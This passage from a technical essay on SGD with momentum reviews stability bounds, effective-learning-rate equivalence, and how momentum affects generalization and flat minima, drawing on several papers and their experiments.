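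Attia and Koren's theorem is about the worst case, and their example is extreme. The curved intervals must sit where the two runs will be at particular steps, so the function depends on η and on the size of the initial difference. Ordinary data is unlikely to produce such a function. The function also ends in a plateau, where both runs can reach the lowest training loss and still be far apart. The instability appears on an example whose own loss still slopes there. Attia and Koren note that a strongly convex loss has a single minimum and that Nesterov's method converges to it quickly from any starting point, so the effect of a small change soon disappears. Adding weight decay to a convex loss makes it strongly convex.

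Attia and Koren also leave open whether some other accelerated method could be more stable. Heavy-ball momentum would not be more stable in the worst case. On some smooth convex losses it cycles forever without approaching the minimum, and they remark that such a cycle can easily be used to prove instability.

### Heavy-ball momentum on a linear loss

Attia and Koren did not study heavy-ball momentum with small batches, the combination usually used in training. In *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (journal version 2024), Ali Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues construct a convex loss for this setting and conclude that the stability gap can become unbounded over several passes.

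The model is a single number w, and the loss on each example is a straight line with slope G or −G. In the original training set every slope is G. In the other set, one example has slope −G. Nothing pulls the runs back together, since the loss has no curvature. After T steps, the expected difference between their losses is

(2ηG²/n) × (T + (T − 1)β + (T − 2)β² + … + β^(T−1)).

In a long run the gap is close to 2ηG²T/(n(1 − β)), so at β = 0.9 it is about ten times as large as without momentum.

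But at β = 0 the formula gives 2ηG²T/n, the upper bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for SGD. The gap for SGD at a constant learning rate therefore also grows without bound on this example when T grows faster than n, as Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Most of the tenfold difference arises because momentum moves the parameters further per gradient. If η/(1 − β) is the same for both methods, heavy-ball momentum at β = 0.9 has the same gap as SGD trained for nine fewer steps.

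Another problem is that the paper confines w to values between −1 and 1 and assumes that the runs never reach the ends. The run on the original set then covers a distance of at most 2. The expected gap is 2G/n times this distance, so it can't exceed 4G/n, and it can grow without bound only if w can too.

The paper also proves that for any β below 1, the gap on this example vanishes as n grows if the learning rates sum to less than order n. Plain SGD needs the same condition. The example therefore shows that momentum multiplies the gap by up to 1/(1 − β), but it is not evidence that momentum makes a stable method unstable.

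### Momentum only at the start

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues propose using momentum only early in training. They prove a stability bound for this method on smooth losses that need not be convex, with a learning rate that falls as c/t. As in the proof for SGD, the runs are identical until they draw the swapped example, which probably does not happen early on, and momentum can do no harm before then.

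The guarantee covers only a brief use of momentum. In the proof, this early period lasts on the order of T^(Lc/(Lc+1)) steps, which is about 170 steps for 5 million training steps and Lc = 0.5, ignoring constants. The proof's bound on how much momentum stretches distances is loose, and at β = 0.9 part of the stability bound grows about sixfold with each additional step of momentum. If the momentum period is a fixed fraction of training, the bound doesn't vanish as n grows.

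Heavy-ball momentum has been proved stable throughout training for strongly convex losses, but only for small β. The proof's condition never allows β above 1/6, and at a condition number of 10,000 it requires β below 0.00007.

In their experiments the momentum period was much longer, fixed at 3,000 steps. A fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units learned to classify letters from the notMNIST dataset in 14,000 steps. For each method, they chose the best of four learning rates and four values of β.

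| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| SGD | 0.360 ± 0.014 |
| Momentum throughout | 0.319 ± 0.003 |
| Momentum for the first 3,000 steps | 0.289 ± 0.004 |

Using momentum only early in training worked best, which fits the proposal. But using momentum throughout also beat plain SGD, which is the opposite of what we would expect if momentum harmed generalization enough to matter. Early momentum may instead have done best because turning momentum off lowers the effective learning rate. When β drops from 0.9 to 0 and η stays the same, that rate falls tenfold, which alone reduces the noise. The experiment didn't test lowering the learning rate by the same factor while keeping momentum on.

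The same confound affects their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which trained a 20-layer network for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01. When β was large, switching off momentum partway through training worked best, while small values of β were useful throughout.

They also trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, for 90 passes with β = 0.9. The gap between training and validation loss was smallest when they stopped using momentum after 50 passes. But the validation loss hardly depended on when they stopped, so the smaller gap did not make the model noticeably better on new images.

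The result closest to a trade-off came from logistic regression with weight decay, trained on at most 500 notMNIST examples. Momentum lowered the training error and, with enough examples, widened the gap between training and test accuracy. As training went on, these effects nearly cancelled, leaving momentum with a negligible benefit to test accuracy.

### A guarantee for every β below 1

Until 2026, the known upper bounds for SGD with momentum on convex losses covered only special cases, such as tiny values of β. Lei and colleagues proved one for every β from 0 up to but not including 1, for both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. It limits on-average model stability, which is a mean squared distance. For heavy-ball momentum with one example per step, the bound is

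(2(1 + β)²/(1 − β)³ + T/((1 − β)²n)) × (8eLη²/n) × (sum of the training losses over all steps),

where e ≈ 2.718. It holds for convex, non-negative losses with curvature at most L, provided that η ≤ (1 − β)²/(L(1 + β)(3 − β)).

The proof has to limit the stretching described above. Lei and colleagues write the difference between the two runs' momentum as a weighted sum of all earlier differences between their gradients. Each step on which both runs draw the same example contributes a term that pulls the runs together, by the same inequality that makes a plain gradient step safe. Momentum adds terms that push them apart, but the condition on η keeps the learning rate small enough that the first kind of term outweighs the second. The proof then only has to bound the effect of the steps on which the runs draw the swapped example.

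For these steps, Lei and colleagues don't need a limit G on the gradients. A non-negative loss with curvature at most L has a squared gradient of at most 2L times its value, so an example that the model already fits well can't change the model much. This is why the training losses appear in the bound. Lowering the training loss sooner makes the stability bound smaller, so momentum can offset part of the stability it loses by speeding up training.

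In the first bracket, the term with T/n comes from the average push that the swapped example gives over many passes. The other term doesn't grow with T/n and matters most in short runs. It produces the factor of 32 at β = 0.9 given in the first section, which becomes 60 with the constant that Lei and colleagues leave out.

### The bound at β = 0.9

After 100 passes, T/n is 100. The first bracket is then 7,220 + 10,000 = 17,220 at β = 0.9 and 2 + 100 = 102 for plain SGD. If the learning rates and training losses are equal, the bound on the squared distance is about 169 times as large with momentum, so the bound on the distance itself is about 13 times as large.

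For the effective learning rates to be equal, η must be ten times smaller with momentum. The bound contains η², so momentum's bound falls by a factor of 100, and the comparison becomes 172 for momentum against 102 for SGD. Taking square roots, momentum's bound on the distance is only about 1.3 times as large as SGD's. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer runs.

| Passes over the data | Ratio of bounds at equal η | Ratio at equal η/(1 − β) |
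|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.03 |

These are ratios of upper bounds, and they do not measure how far apart real runs end up. The ratio of 4.9 after a single pass may reflect the proof more than momentum. On a quadratic, the formulas in the previous section give heavy-ball momentum and SGD the same jitter at equal effective learning rates far below the stability limit. On the linear loss above, the expected gaps are also nearly the same.

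### The same excess risk, but no speed-up

Lei and colleagues combined the stability bound with a bound on the optimization error to bound the excess risk. For the parameters averaged over the run, they obtained a bound of order √(R/n), where n is the number of training examples and R is the test loss of the best possible model. If R is below 1/n, the bound is of order 1/n. Both results hold for any β below 1 and match what SGD achieves. In general, no method can guarantee an excess risk better than order 1/√n.

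On these losses, then, momentum need not worsen the best guarantee for new data. But they get this result with settings that make momentum behave much like plain SGD. They set η proportional to 1 − β, so the effective learning rate is the same for every β. They also require T to be at least of order n/(1 − β), which at β = 0.9 means ten times as many steps as without momentum. The theorem therefore doesn't show that momentum can speed up training while keeping this guarantee.

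The limit on η is a more basic obstacle. At β = 0.9 the theorem allows η up to 0.0025/L, which is an effective learning rate of 0.025/L. For plain SGD it allows a rate of 0.33/L, about 13 times as high.

In the previous section's worked case, at the β of the fastest heavy-ball setting, the theorem covers learning rates only up to η ≈ 0.00038/L, about 10,000 times less than that setting uses and too small for acceleration. With exact gradients, cutting the error a millionfold at the theorem's maximum learning rate would take about 14 million steps, compared with about 690 for the fastest heavy-ball setting and 138,000 for gradient descent with η = 1/L.

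So the guarantee doesn't apply to the settings at which momentum is much faster than gradient descent. Lei and colleagues' method of proof stops working there because the shared steps no longer pull the runs together strongly enough to cancel the stretching. They don't prove that momentum is unstable at those settings.

### Why this does not contradict exponential instability

Attia and Koren's method uses the whole training set at every step, so the swapped example influences the two runs from the first step. In the setting of Lei and colleagues, each step uses one random example, so the chance that the runs have used the swapped example after T steps is at most T/n. With 50,000 examples and 150 steps, that chance is at most 0.3%, so the two models are identical in at least 99.7% of cases.

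The two results also use different kinds of stability. Attia and Koren could design the worst pair of training sets and the worst test example, whereas the bound of Lei and colleagues is an average over typical training sets.

The learning rates differ as well. Attia and Koren use the classical Nesterov schedule, in which β rises towards 1 during training, with η up to 1/L. Under such a schedule, Lei and colleagues' main proof would allow η of only about 1/(LT²). The exponent in Attia and Koren's lower bound is proportional to ηLT, so their exponential growth would disappear at that learning rate too.

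For Nesterov schedules with larger learning rates, Lei and colleagues give a separate bound that holds for any sequence of β values between 0 and 1 and grows as a power of T. The bound follows because two runs can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from their common starting point, and they separate only if they have drawn the swapped example. Once T reaches n, the second part of this argument no longer helps, and the bound stops improving with the size of the training set. The bound shows that the average distance between runs can't grow exponentially, but it doesn't guarantee a small generalization gap for training over many passes.

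### Tests that change two things at once

Lei and colleagues also measured the distance between pairs of runs. They trained logistic regression models on eight public datasets with 2,000 to 581,012 examples each, using 80% of each dataset for training. For every setting, they ran the method on the training set and on a copy with one example changed, starting both runs from the same parameters, and repeated this 100 times.

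In tests with η fixed at 0.01, the distance between the runs grew as β increased from 0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, for both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. With β fixed at 0.9, the distance also grew as η increased from 0.001 to 0.1.

Both patterns agree with the bounds, but they don't separate the effect of momentum from that of a larger effective learning rate. Raising β from 0 to 0.99 at η = 0.01 increases the effective learning rate of heavy-ball momentum, η/(1 − β), from 0.01 to 1, and so does raising η from 0.001 to 0.1 at β = 0.9. Plain SGD with a learning rate 100 times larger would also have moved further in response to the changed example.

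The tests measured the distance between the parameters but not the training or test loss, so they can't show whether the larger distance came with a worse model. A more informative test would lower η as β rises to keep η/(1 − β) constant, and would measure test loss as well as distance.

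## The second view: momentum is mostly a larger learning rate

The reason for holding η/(1 − β) constant is that momentum applies every gradient many times over. Under the heavy-ball rule, a gradient g moves the parameters by ηg on its own step, by βηg on the next, by β²ηg on the one after, and so on. The moves add up to

η(1 + β + β² + …)g = ηg/(1 − β).

The factor η/(1 − β) is the effective learning rate, written α from here on. At β = 0.9, α is ten times η. On the second view, α is nearly all that matters as long as it is small, so plain SGD with learning rate α would train as fast and generalize as well as SGD with momentum. Momentum could then harm generalization only in the way that raising the learning rate of plain SGD could.

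### The point the parameters would coast to

Suppose that all gradients became zero once the parameters reached θₜ. Momentum would still carry them on, by β times the last move, then β² times, and so on. They would come to rest at

yₜ = θₜ + (β/(1 − β))(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) = (θₜ − βθₜ₋₁)/(1 − β).

Lei and colleagues use this point to bound the optimization error, because it moves in a very simple way. Subtracting βθₜ from both sides of the heavy-ball rule gives

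θₜ₊₁ − βθₜ = θₜ − βθₜ₋₁ − ηg(θₜ),

and dividing by 1 − β gives

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − αg(θₜ).

This is a step of plain SGD with learning rate α, and the result is exact for any loss and any gradient noise. The same algebra gives Nesterov momentum the same effective learning rate.

This update differs from SGD only in taking the gradient at θₜ, where the parameters are, instead of at yₜ, where they are heading. In the example from the first section, with curvature 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, α is 1. Plain SGD at this rate goes from 1 to the minimum at 0 in one step and stays there. The coasting point also goes from 1 to 0 on the first step, but the parameters have only reached 0.9. The next gradient is therefore 0.9 instead of 0, and the coasting point moves on to −0.9.

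### How much the lag matters

The distance between yₜ and θₜ is β/(1 − β) times the length of the last move. If no gradient is longer than G, then by the bound of Lei and colleagues this distance is at most βαG/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 that is 9αG, the length of nine SGD steps. A linear loss reaches this limit because its gradient never changes, so on the linear loss in the previous section, momentum had the same stability gap as SGD trained for nine fewer steps. If the gradients are pure noise, they partly cancel and the typical distance is about two steps.

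The lag doesn't matter where the loss is linear, because the gradient is the same at both points. In a direction with curvature λ, the two gradients differ by λ times the distance between the points. While the parameters move steadily towards the minimum, the gradient at the lagging point is too large by a fraction of about βαλ/(1 − β), or 9αλ at β = 0.9. For the two methods to agree to within 1%, αλ must be about 0.001 or less.

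For steeper directions we need the exact solution. With exact gradients, the distance x from the minimum follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁.

Substituting xₜ = rᵗ gives r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. Below the oscillation threshold from the first section, ηλ = (1 − √β)², this equation has two real roots, and x shrinks smoothly at a rate set by the larger one. Such a direction is called overdamped. Above the threshold, the roots are complex conjugates with product β, so both have size √β, which is why the oscillations shrink at the same rate however steep the direction is.

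Oscillation begins when the effective learning rate α satisfies αλ = (1 − √β)/(1 + √β), which is about 0.026 at β = 0.9. The table gives the factor by which each method shrinks the error per step at equal α.

| αλ | SGD | Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.949, oscillating |
| 1 | 0 | 0.949, oscillating |
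| 3 | diverges | 0.949, oscillating |

In flat directions the methods are almost the same. In moderately steep ones SGD converges faster, but this rarely matters over a long run, because momentum's oscillations halve every 13 steps and the flat directions take far longer to converge. The important difference is in the last row. SGD diverges once αλ exceeds 2, whereas heavy-ball momentum with exact gradients stays stable up to 2(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 38. SGD therefore can't match momentum at effective learning rates that put αλ between these limits.

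### Why averaging does not remove the noise

Each momentum step is a weighted average of recent gradients, so a single step is less noisy than an SGD step, but the noise builds up again over many steps. Wang and colleagues explain why with a simple example in their paper on the marginal value of momentum. The true gradient is the same everywhere, and each measured gradient adds independent noise of variance σ². At equal α, the variance of a single momentum step is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of an SGD step, or 1/19 at β = 0.9.

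After 1,000 steps, the position has a variance of 1,000α²σ² in the SGD run and about 990α²σ² in the momentum run. The momentum run's variance would be only about 53α²σ² if its steps were independent, but successive steps contain much of the same noise, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Every gradient is eventually applied in full, so the momentum run is missing only the noise from the parts of recent gradients not yet applied. At β = 0.9, this lowers the variance by 9.5 steps' worth, however long the run is.

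The path does look smoother with momentum. Wang and colleagues describe a limit of small learning rates in which SGD's path becomes arbitrarily long while momentum's path approaches a straight line, but both runs end in the same place. So a smoother training curve is not evidence of a better model.

Curvature changes this picture only slightly if αλ is small. Rewritten in terms of α, the formulas for the steady variance on a quadratic with additive noise become

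- SGD: V = ασ² / (λ(2 − αλ))
- Heavy-ball: V = ασ² / (λ(2 − αλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)))

At β = 0.9 and αλ = 0.01, the two variances differ by 0.5%. At αλ = 1, the variance under momentum is about half of SGD's. So when both methods are stable at the same α, momentum does not amplify this kind of noise more than SGD does.

This also explains the noise amplification in the case with κ = 10,000, where the fastest heavy-ball setting had 50 times the variance of the fastest gradient descent. The heavy-ball setting's effective learning rate is 100 and gradient descent's is 2.00, which is also a ratio of 50. Momentum's speed there comes from an effective learning rate at which gradient descent would diverge, and that learning rate also causes the extra noise.

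A possible exception is the start of training. Meta AI's *A deeper understanding of the role of momentum in non-convex optimization* (2020) summarizes an analysis by Aaron Defazio in which momentum cancels the contribution of noise to the convergence bound as long as the accumulated gradients point roughly the same way as the true gradient. This happens mainly in early iterations, so momentum should help most then and less towards the end. However, the result is about an upper bound, and momentum's bound is at best almost as tight as SGD's, so it doesn't establish that momentum beats SGD at the same α.

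### The proof for online learning

Engineers noticed the connection with the learning rate long before deep learning. Tugay and Tanik reported in 1989 that, on a quadratic loss, heavy-ball momentum and SGD at the matched rate learn equally fast at first and settle at similar errors. Yuan, Ying and Sayed proved in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning* (2016) that the two runs also stay close at every step in between. They studied online learning, where each step uses a new example and the learning rate stays constant so that the model can keep adapting.

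If the loss is strongly convex and smooth, β is not too close to 1 and the learning rate α is sufficiently small, the mean squared distance between the momentum run and the SGD run is at most of order α^1.5 at every step, or α² if the loss is quadratic. This result also covers Nesterov momentum. The mean squared distance of either run from the minimum settles at order α, so as α shrinks, the two runs approach each other faster than they approach the minimum.

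Yuan and colleagues checked this in simulations. When they cut α from 0.01 to 0.0001 in a linear regression, the largest mean squared distance between the runs fell by a factor of 10,000, as the α² rule predicts. In logistic regression it fell by a factor of about 4,000, which is between the predictions of the two rules.

They also showed that the conclusion depends on which learning rates are compared. In a linear regression with ten parameters, they first ran both SGD and momentum with η = 0.003. With β = 0.9, momentum converged faster but settled at a much larger error. They then lowered momentum's η to 0.0003, and its curve became almost indistinguishable from SGD's.

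In another run, Yuan and colleagues lowered β in stages, from 0.9 for the first 100 steps to about 0.23 for the next 100 and lower after that. Momentum then kept its early speed and reached SGD's low final error. Plain SGD did the same when its learning rate followed η/(1 − β) as β fell. The early-momentum experiments in the previous section lacked this control. In these regression problems, at least, lowering momentum had the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

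The match also held on CIFAR-10 for two neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. A six-layer fully connected network reached about 90% accuracy in 80 passes through the data, with momentum at η = 0.01 and with SGD at η = 0.1. A small convolutional network reached 94% accuracy on its training images in ten passes with momentum at η = 0.001, the best of five values. Its curve overlapped with that of SGD at η = 0.01. Yuan and colleagues were studying optimization, so these experiments support the claim about speed more than any claim about generalization.

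The equivalence fails at larger learning rates. Yuan and colleagues give a five-parameter example in which SGD converges at η = 0.4 but Nesterov momentum with β = 0.5 diverges at the same η. They conclude that momentum can narrow the range of stable learning rates. But the momentum run has an effective learning rate of 0.8, and SGD would also diverge at that rate, since the standard calculation puts its limit for this problem at about 0.57. The example therefore illustrates how comparisons at equal η can mislead, more than it shows a failure specific to momentum.

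### Beyond convex losses

Wang and colleagues dropped the assumption of convexity and required only that the two runs have nearly the same distribution, not that they stay close together. Quantities such as the expected test loss then nearly agree. This weaker requirement suits the question about generalization, since users care how good the model is, not which of many equally good models they get.

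Their theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/α. Over those steps, the expected value of any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters differs between the methods by at most a constant times √(α/(1 − β)). The theorem allows the gradient noise to grow as α shrinks, as it does when people reduce the batch size and learning rate together. If the noise instead faded as the learning rate fell, the two methods would agree trivially, because both would follow the exact gradient.

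The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, √(α/(1 − β)) is 1, so the theorem does not rule out large differences. With α = 0.001 and the same β, the value is still 0.1.

A second theorem covers the much longer period, of order 1/α² steps, after the training loss has reached its minimum. In large networks the best parameter values often form a connected surface, and gradient noise slowly pushes the parameters along it. Earlier work had found that, under certain conditions, SGD drifts towards flatter parts of this surface, which can improve generalization. Wang and colleagues proved that momentum produces the same drift in the limit of small α, so it neither increases nor reduces this benefit.

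Their experiments test whether this carries over to learning rates that people use. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on five text classification tasks, with 512 training examples per class and batches of two to eight. They chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each method and measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples, averaged over five random training subsets.

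| Task | SGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| TREC (question type) | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.0% | 83.7% |

The largest difference, 0.7 points on SNLI, is about the size of the spread between training subsets. With a prompt added to each example, the largest difference was 0.6 points, this time in favour of SGD. Momentum had no detectable effect on generalization in these experiments.

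They also trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They searched for the best learning rate for momentum at β = 0.9, then ran SGD at the matching α. The two performed comparably with batches of 1,024 images, but momentum was clearly better with larger batches.

### Where momentum's advantage comes from

Large batches allow learning rates large enough that curvature limits SGD. To separate this effect from any noise reduction, Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512. They first ran SGD with and without momentum at the effective learning rate that worked best with momentum, then made the steps ℓ times smaller and took ℓ times as many.

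Normally this would also weaken the effect of the noise, so they increased the noise variance in each gradient by a factor of ℓ. For ℓ = 4, they did this by taking 1.82 times the gradient of one batch and subtracting 0.82 times the gradient of another, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

Each SGD step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate α, while noise and curvature each raise it by an amount proportional to α². If the steps are four times smaller and there are four times as many, the decreases add up to the same total. The total effect of noise also stays the same if the noise variance is four times larger, since 4 × 1/16 × 4 = 1. The total effect of curvature falls to a quarter, since 4 × 1/16 = 1/4.

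| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | SGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Normal steps | 89.35% | 92.68% |
| Steps four times smaller (ℓ = 4) | 91.96% | 91.94% |

Momentum's 3.3-point lead disappeared when the effect of curvature shrank, even though the noise stayed as strong. If momentum had helped by reducing noise, the lead should have remained. Momentum seems instead to have kept training stable in steep directions, where SGD was close to instability.

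Momentum's lead over SGD at normal step sizes probably overstates its practical benefit, because SGD ran at the best learning rate for momentum instead of its own best rate. But shrinking the steps made the momentum run 0.7 points worse. Large steps may themselves have helped, and if so, a method that works with them can generalize better than the small-step theory predicts.

### Batches with different curvatures

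Small batches take away most of momentum's extra stability. Different batches have different curvatures, and this is a source of noise that can make training diverge. Andreyev and colleagues derive the stability limit for a single direction near a minimum that fits every example. If a is the average curvature and s² its variance between batches, the largest stable η under heavy-ball momentum satisfies

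1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β)).

Multiplying by 1 − β turns this into a limit on the effective learning rate:

1/α = a(1 − β)/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a).

The second term, which comes from the noise, doesn't depend on β. Momentum shrinks only the first term, by a factor of 19 at β = 0.9. With a = 1 and no variance, the limit on α is 2 for SGD and 38 for momentum. With a variance of 1 the limits are 1 and 1.9, and with a variance of 10 they are 0.18 and 0.20. So when batches are small enough, momentum and SGD become unstable at almost the same effective learning rate, even though the derivation doesn't assume that they follow the same path.

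Andreyev and colleagues found that momentum and SGD follow different paths. They trained a small fully connected network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with batches of four, using either momentum at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 or SGD at η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at about the same level in both runs, but their parameters were about as far from each other as each was from its starting point. The runs were far apart even after allowing for one moving along the same path faster than the other. Their outputs on 10,000 test images also differed substantially.

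So the step-by-step agreement that Yuan and colleagues proved for small learning rates does not extend to this network. As Andreyev and colleagues point out, the result is still compatible with the weaker claim of Wang and colleagues, because two runs can be far apart and still be equally likely outcomes of the same process. Checking whether that is the case here would require knowing how far apart two SGD runs end up when they differ only in batch order, which the comparison doesn't include.

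### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Raising β from 0 to 0.9 at the same η increases the effective learning rate tenfold, so a fair comparison pairs SGD at η = 0.1 with momentum at η = 0.01. The effective rates must match throughout the run, including during warm-up and after any change in η or β.

Versions of momentum that multiply each new gradient by 1 − β don't need this correction, because their η is already the effective learning rate.

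Matching α doesn't work when momentum runs at a rate too high for SGD. SGD then diverges or trains badly, as it seems to have done in the large-batch experiments, and the comparison shows only that the rate was too high. To choose between the methods, one should tune the learning rate for each separately, over a range wide enough that neither optimum lies at the edge, and then compare test error. Any difference can include the benefit of a larger effective learning rate, so it doesn't by itself show that momentum leads to better models for any other reason.

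## The third view: momentum helps models generalize

When Jelassi and Li tuned the learning rate separately for training with and without momentum, momentum still gave higher test accuracy. They attribute the gain to old gradients that momentum carries into late training. Other researchers argue that momentum steers training towards flat minima, where the loss curves gently, and that models at flat minima do better on new data.

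### Training on all the images at once

Jelassi and Li trained two image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. Each step used either 128 images or all 50,000. The runs lasted 300 passes through the data, long enough to reach zero training error. The learning rate fell tenfold after 190 passes and again after 265. They tuned the learning rate and β for each method and averaged five runs. They turned off batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, because both affect generalization on their own.

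Momentum raised test accuracy for both networks on both datasets. It helped more with full batches than with batches of 128, and it made no difference with tiny batches. Full-batch gradients contain no batch noise, so the full-batch gain can't come from smoothing that noise.

The gain nearly disappeared when they switched batch normalization and data augmentation back on. Momentum then made no difference for small and medium batches and helped slightly for large ones. Practitioners usually use both techniques, so the benefit in ordinary image training is probably modest.

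The second view also predicts a gain that grows with batch size, since momentum allows effective learning rates too high for plain gradient descent when batches are large. Leclerc and Madry found in 2020 that plain SGD could match momentum with an even larger learning rate. Jelassi and Li note this finding and suspect that data augmentation and batch normalization explain it.

The kind of data matters too. Jelassi and Li drew 500 training points from a normal distribution and had a "teacher" network label them. They then trained four kinds of network on labels from five kinds of teacher. In the 20 comparisons, momentum led by at most 0.8 points and trailed by as much as 2.3 points (78.6% against 80.9%). Momentum did not help in general, so Jelassi and Li looked for a property of images that would explain the difference.

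### How old gradients keep a shared feature alive

Their explanation is about features that are strong in most examples and faint in the rest. A car's wheel, for instance, is easy to see from some angles and hard from others. In their model of such data, each example has several patches. One contains the shared feature, whose sign gives the label, and the others contain random noise that differs between examples. Most examples are easy because their feature is strong, but a small fraction μ are hard because theirs is faint.

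The classifier is a small network whose units cube their inputs. It trains on the logistic loss, which is close to zero for an example once the network classifies it confidently. Consider a single unit with weight c on the feature. An example whose feature has strength s pushes c upwards in proportion to

3s³c² / (1 + e^((sc)³)).

Suppose 90% of the examples have s = 1 and the rest have s = 0.1. At c = 1 the average push is 0.73. At c = 2 the unit classifies the easy examples confidently, and the average push is only 0.004. The hard examples would need c = 20 for the same confidence, but they hardly push c because their s³ is only 0.001.

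Under plain gradient descent, c therefore stalls. The hard examples still have a high loss, and the network lowers it fastest by memorizing the noise patches of each one. Once their loss falls, little gradient remains to increase c. The memorized noise doesn't help on a new hard example, and the feature's contribution is too small to determine the answer.

With momentum, the update still contains large gradients from earlier steps, when the easy examples dominated training, and those gradients point along the shared feature. They keep raising c for about 1/(1 − β) more steps. In the proof, this increases c by a factor of about 1/√(1 − β), ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor is about 3 at β = 0.9 and 10 at β = 0.99, so in the example above, β would have to be about 0.99 for c to grow large enough to classify the hard examples. The network then classifies them by the shared feature,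 and their loss falls to nearly zero before it learns their noise.

Jelassi and Li prove that gradient descent reaches a very low training error on this data with or without momentum. But plain gradient descent has a test error of at least about μ, the share of hard examples, while momentum's test error is a vanishing fraction of μ.

In the terms of the previous section, the parameters lag so far behind the coasting point that the easy examples keep producing large gradients for too long, and the coasting point overshoots. Overshooting would be wasteful on a parabola, but it does no harm on the logistic loss, where a larger c only makes correct answers more confident.

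The theorem is a counterexample to the idea that only the effective learning rate α matters. In the form of momentum that Jelassi and Li use, η is already α, and they let gradient descent use any η up to about the same size. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent at larger learning rates. The two methods differ because momentum's memory lasts far longer than the network takes to fit the easy examples. The proof sets 1 − β to roughly 1/d, where d is the dimension of a patch, so β would be about 0.999 for d = 1,000.

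The mechanism also depends on the loss being non-convex. If a convex loss has only one minimum, every method that converges ends up there, so the choice of optimizer can't affect the final model.

### Testing the mechanism

Jelassi and Li first compared training with and without momentum on 20,000 examples simulated from their own model of the data, using β = 0.9 for momentum and the best learning rate for each method. Both methods fitted the training set and did well on easy test examples, but only momentum did well on hard ones.

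They then made some of CIFAR-10 harder by shuffling the colour channels of a random 10% of the training and test images, which leaves the shapes intact. VGG-19 reached 100% training accuracy with and without momentum.

| Full-batch training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on shuffled images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 68.33% | 34.80% |
| With momentum | 79.47% | 53.30% |

Momentum's lead was 18.5 points on the shuffled images and 11.1 points in the first column. The larger lead on shuffled images fits the mechanism, but those images are only a tenth of the test set and account for less than a fifth of the overall gain. Momentum also led by ten or more points on ordinary images. Some of those may be hard in the theory's sense, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from a general advantage of larger effective learning rates.

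### A penalty on steep gradients

One argument is that flat minima generalize better because the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss. Suppose its minimum is 0.01 away in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 40, the test loss at the training minimum is 40 × 0.01²/2 = 0.002 above its lowest value, compared with 0.038 if the curvature is 760. Another argument is that models at flat minima are simpler, because their parameters can be rounded coarsely without losing accuracy and so can be described briefly. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this idea to work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

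Gradient descent has a slight preference for flat regions even without momentum. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Following the gradient continuously for the same time would multiply it by e^(−ηλ), which is a little larger. Gradient descent therefore moves as if the curvature were about λ + ηλ²/2. That is the curvature of the modified loss

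E + (η/4)|∇E|²,

where E is the original loss. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020 that gradient descent follows this modified loss more closely than the original one for smooth losses in general. The second term penalizes steep gradients, which steers the path away from sharply curved regions.

Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, derived the corresponding loss for heavy-ball momentum. In terms of the effective learning rate it is

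E + (α/4) · ((1 + β)/(1 − β)) · |∇E|².

At β = 0.9 the penalty is 19 times as strong as that of plain gradient descent with the same α, and it shrinks as α shrinks. The penalty is consistent with the second view because it is another description of the lag between the parameters and the coasting point. It raises the apparent curvature by a fraction 9.5αλ, of which the lag accounts for 9αλ. At αλ = 0.01, the penalty explains why heavy-ball momentum multiplied the error by 0.989 per step in the previous section's table, while SGD multiplied it by 0.990.

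With random batches, the average penalty has two parts. One is the formula above, and the other is proportional to F, the variance of the batch gradient. Momentum also multiplies the strength of the main force. Dividing Ghosh and colleagues' expression for the second part by that strength gives (α/4)F, the same as for SGD at the same α. F grows as batches get smaller, so with small batches this shared part makes up most of the penalty, and momentum adds little to what SGD already does.

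### Evidence for the penalty

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-parameter model that predicts w₁w₂x. Its training loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ equals a certain number, so its minima form a curve. They started four runs at the same point with α = 0.01 and β = 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Runs with larger β ended with smaller w₁² + w₂². The curvature at a minimum is proportional to this sum, so runs with more momentum reached flatter minima. But all the minima have the same w₁w₂ and therefore make the same predictions, so none generalizes better than another.

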